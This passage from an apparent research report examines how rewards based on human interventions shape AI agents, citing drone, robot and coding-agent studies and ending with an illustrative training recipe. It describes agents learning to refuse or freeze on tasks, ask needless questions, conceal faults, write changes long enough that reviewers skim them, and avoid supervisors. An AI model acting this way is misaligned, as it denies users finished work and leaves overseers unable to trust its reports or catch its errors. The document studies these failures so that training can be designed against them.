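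*Safety Filtering While Training* examines a different approach, which keeps the filter on but penalizes the agent for each correction. A simulated drone flew a figure of eight and could score up to 250 points for staying close to its path. During training, the researchers subtracted α times the squared size of the filter's correction from the score. They tested each policy with and without the filter, and left the penalty out of the test scores.

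| Training | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a light penalty, the drone did well with the filter but could barely follow its path without it. A weight of 10 removed this loss on average, although the unfiltered scores varied widely. The best weight depends on whether the drone will keep the filter. If it will, a weight of 1 gives the highest score, but that would be a very poor choice for a drone that later has to fly without it.

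All the policies, even those with good scores, broke the safety limits on position, speed or angle when the filter was off, though heavier penalties led to fewer violations. The drone trained without a filter had the highest unfiltered score partly because it wasn't held to those limits.

### Giving credit only for the system's own work

Neither a penalty nor a complete record is enough if the system still gets credit for what people did after stepping in. Wagener and colleagues avoid this by ending the recorded episode at the override, but this also prevents the algorithm from learning from the correction.

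Imitating the correction isn't always better. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that human interventions were often poor demonstrations, worse than both a trained policy and people's demonstrations of the whole task. Some corrections also followed a different strategy from the robot's. For example, a person might steer the robot toward gripping an object from the left when it was learning to grip from the right. By the end of training, the robot's own choices were at least as good as the person's corrections. In tests with four people, a method that only imitated the corrections learned something useful but did worse than one that treated them as hints about what to explore.

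When a person takes over from an AI system, that is better evidence that something went wrong than of what the system should have done. For most tasks, engineers need a simulation or a replay to find out what would have happened if the person hadn't stepped in. This is easier with code, because they can save the assistant's draft before anyone changes it and run it later.

For the refund fault, developers could turn the reviewer's correction into a test, such as one that refunds half an order. If the original draft fails the test and the corrected version passes, the assistant made the mistake and gets no credit for the repair. If both versions pass every test that the requirements justify, the reviewer may only have changed the style, and the assistant isn't blamed for the change.

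### What automatic checks add for coding agents

Checks before human review can leave fewer mistakes for people to catch. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) compared 17 ways of organising such checks, using seven coding models. The tests were 31 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 software problems from SWE-bench. Costs in the table are multiples of the cost without added checks.

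| Type of check | Accuracy change, Terminal-Bench (points) | Accuracy change, SWE-bench (points) | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Self-check at the end | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76 if it rejects the work | 1.48–1.56 if it rejects the work |
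| Review by a separate model | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25 | 1.00–1.04 |

Having a separate, cheaper model review the work gave the best return. The reviewer could run its own tests but not change the code, and the agent made the repairs. In one task, an agent converting a COBOL program had tested its work and found nothing wrong. The reviewer tried a subtraction with a negative result and found that the new program wrote a minus sign where the old one didn't, which broke the file format.

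Extra reviewers helped a little more. On Terminal-Bench, using four reviewers instead of one raised accuracy by 3.1 points and the total cost by a third. These figures are averages over seven models and a small selection of tasks, and individual models sometimes got worse, so a company's gains may differ.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, tested how much it matters who writes the tests. One copy of Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services and wrote tests for them. Another copy, which hadn't seen the first one's conversation, wrote its own tests from the specification, then added more after reading the code. The researchers then ran the tests on versions of the services with 46 deliberate faults.

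The builder's own tests caught 85.1% of the faults. The independent copy's tests caught 90.6% when it worked from the specification alone, which took about 67,000 extra tokens per service. When it also read the code, its tests caught 95.4%, and this took about 126,000 extra tokens. The builder had often handled a subtle case correctly without testing it, so a later change could have broken it unnoticed. Tests by another company's model also caught 85.1%, but that model may have been weaker at this task, and the comparison covers only one pair of models.

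Independent tests can also be wrong. If every failed test had blocked a release, the most thorough version would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Many of these tests failed because of a defect in the researchers' testing software, but without that defect, it would still have blocked 8 of the 15 runs. Engineers should confirm that a failed test is valid before they penalize the AI system for it in training.

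These studies added checks to finished models and didn't retrain them. If a company later trains an agent on the reviewed result, the score should still depend on the first draft, unless the reviewing model will always be there. Sion and April also suggest giving the builder the input that caused a failure but not the test itself, so that it can't tailor its code to the tests.

### Why penalizing corrections can backfire

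The strongest argument against penalizing interventions is that a system can reduce them without making fewer mistakes, most easily by doing nothing. Under Luo and colleagues' scoring, a robot that stands still scores 0, the best possible result, unless someone takes over because it is idle. In the earlier driving study, a car trained with a flat penalty for takeovers never left its starting point.

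If an agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time, earns 10 points for each success and is corrected after each failure, a penalty of 20 per correction makes an attempt worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average. With a penalty of 60, an attempt is worth −4, so refusing the task scores better. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) reports a similar effect from penalizing physical effort. When the penalty was too large, a simulated arm in one version of the experiment didn't move at all.

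An agent can also ask needless questions, as Composer did. If a corrected edit loses 5 points and only 2% of edits need correction, editing loses an average of 0.1 points. The agent then scores better by asking a question that carries no penalty, even if answering it takes the user five minutes. Penalizing questions too heavily leads to the opposite problem, which Wang and colleagues call a "clarification spiral". The agent starts work on a wrong assumption, the user rejects the result and explains again, and another misunderstanding follows.

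Concealment is harder to detect. Suppose an agent loses 5 points each time people correct it, and people eventually discover 20% of the faults it doesn't report. The agent scores higher on average by staying silent unless it loses more than 25 points for each fault discovered later. An agent could also avoid supervision by writing changes so long that reviewers skim them. The warehouse robot that stayed indoors did something similar when it avoided the place where people interrupted it. An agent can learn these behaviors without intending to deceive anyone if its score is higher when people notice less.

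Experiments have shown freezing, and Cursor saw needless questions in practice. The concern about concealment rests more on incentives. The drone and grid experiments couldn't have revealed concealment, because the filter or shield checked every action the policy proposed. Their good results with penalties therefore don't show that the same penalties would be safe for an agent that writes its own progress reports.

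A safer approach is to penalize the assistant for the original mistake. A refund error should bring the same penalty whether a reviewer fixes it or a customer finds it, so that the assistant gains nothing by avoiding the reviewer.

| What happens | Charge for corrections | Charge for mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer fixes a real fault | Yes | Yes |
| A reviewer rewrites sound code to suit a preference | Yes | No |
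| Nobody notices a fault | No | Only if a later check finds it |
| The agent reports its own fault and a reviewer fixes it | Yes | Yes, but less |

Penalizing mistakes also works better than penalizing corrections when supervision becomes less reliable. If the AI is penalized only for corrections, its total penalty shrinks as reviewers miss more mistakes, which is why the delivery robot could return to the fast route after its supervisor became complacent.

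Corrections leave a record, but uncorrected mistakes are hard to measure because someone has to find them first. One option is to check a random 10% of all finished work and multiply the penalty for each mistake found there by ten. If the intended penalty is 5, the agent loses 50 for each mistake the check finds, an average of 5 across all mistakes. Training becomes less stable because the agent gets a few large penalties instead of many small ones.

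The checks will also miss some faults. If they find 60% of the faults the agent doesn't report, the average penalty for not reporting one is only 3. The penalty for reporting a fault must then be less than 3, or the agent will still score better by saying nothing.

Penalizing mistakes doesn't prevent freezing, either. In one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, an agent without a shield lost 1,000 points if a patrolling robot caught it and 1 point for each step. It learned to stay in a corner for the whole episode, which scored about −100; the best possible score was 991. Engineers also have to penalize the agent for leaving work unfinished.

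### A training recipe for one coding agent

These remedies could be combined for the assistant that works on the payment system. The example below measures everything in minutes of developers' time, so the assistant's score is roughly the time it saves them. The experiments give some support to the individual parts, but the combination and its numbers are only an illustration, and a company would have to test them.

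For each task, engineers keep a log like the one used to detect offloading. It records the assistant's first draft separately from people's corrections, along with the time people spent. They add the assistant's final report, and they include abandoned tasks as well as those that people rescued.

Training then scores the first draft, before any reviewer has touched it. Suppose a task would take a developer 60 minutes.

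| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| The assistant completes the task | +60 |
| It leaves the task undone | 0 |
| The draft contains a fault that it didn't report | −40 on average |
| The draft contains a fault that it reported precisely | −20 |
| A user spends a minute answering a question | −1 |
| It runs the slow test | −1 |
| A reviewer comments or overrides it | 0 |

Engineers use independent tests and random checks to find unreported faults. If they find 60% of them, the penalty for each one found has to be about 67 points for the average across all unreported faults to be 40. Engineers confirm that the code violates the requirements before deducting any points. The penalty for a reported fault is smaller because the fault is quicker to repair, but the report has to identify the problem. A general warning that the code may contain errors does not reduce the penalty.

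Suppose, as before, that the slow test would catch a fault in one draft out of ten. The assistant loses an average of 0.1 × 40 = 4 points if it skips the test and about 1 point if it runs it, so training favours running it. If the score counted only the faults missed by a reviewer who catches 95% of them, the assistant would lose just 0.2 points on average by skipping the test. The new score gives the assistant the same reason to be careful no matter how good its reviewers are.

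The same penalties apply when the assistant chooses between asking the user a question and guessing. If a question takes the user three minutes and a guess would cause a fault 20% of the time, asking loses 3 points and guessing loses 8 on average, so the assistant should ask. If a guess would cause a fault only 5% of the time, guessing loses 2 points on average, so the assistant should go ahead without asking.

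Engineers also train the assistant on practice tasks in a copy of the company's software, where faulty refunds can go through without harming anyone. They start with an automatic reviewer and gradually remove it, so the assistant encounters failures that the reviewer would have prevented.

To check whether the recipe works, they repeat the earlier test for learned reliance. They train some copies on the new score and others on the old score for merged changes. In each group, some copies train with reviewers who catch 50% of faults and others with reviewers who catch 95%. If the recipe works, copies trained on the new score should run the slow test about equally often whichever reviewers they had, while those trained on the old one should run it less often after training with the better reviewers.

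The engineers also compare how many tasks the assistant leaves unfinished, how many questions it asks, how long its changes are and how accurate its final reports are. If faults fall but unfinished tasks rise, the assistant may have learned to avoid difficult work, and the engineers should correct the score before releasing the assistant.
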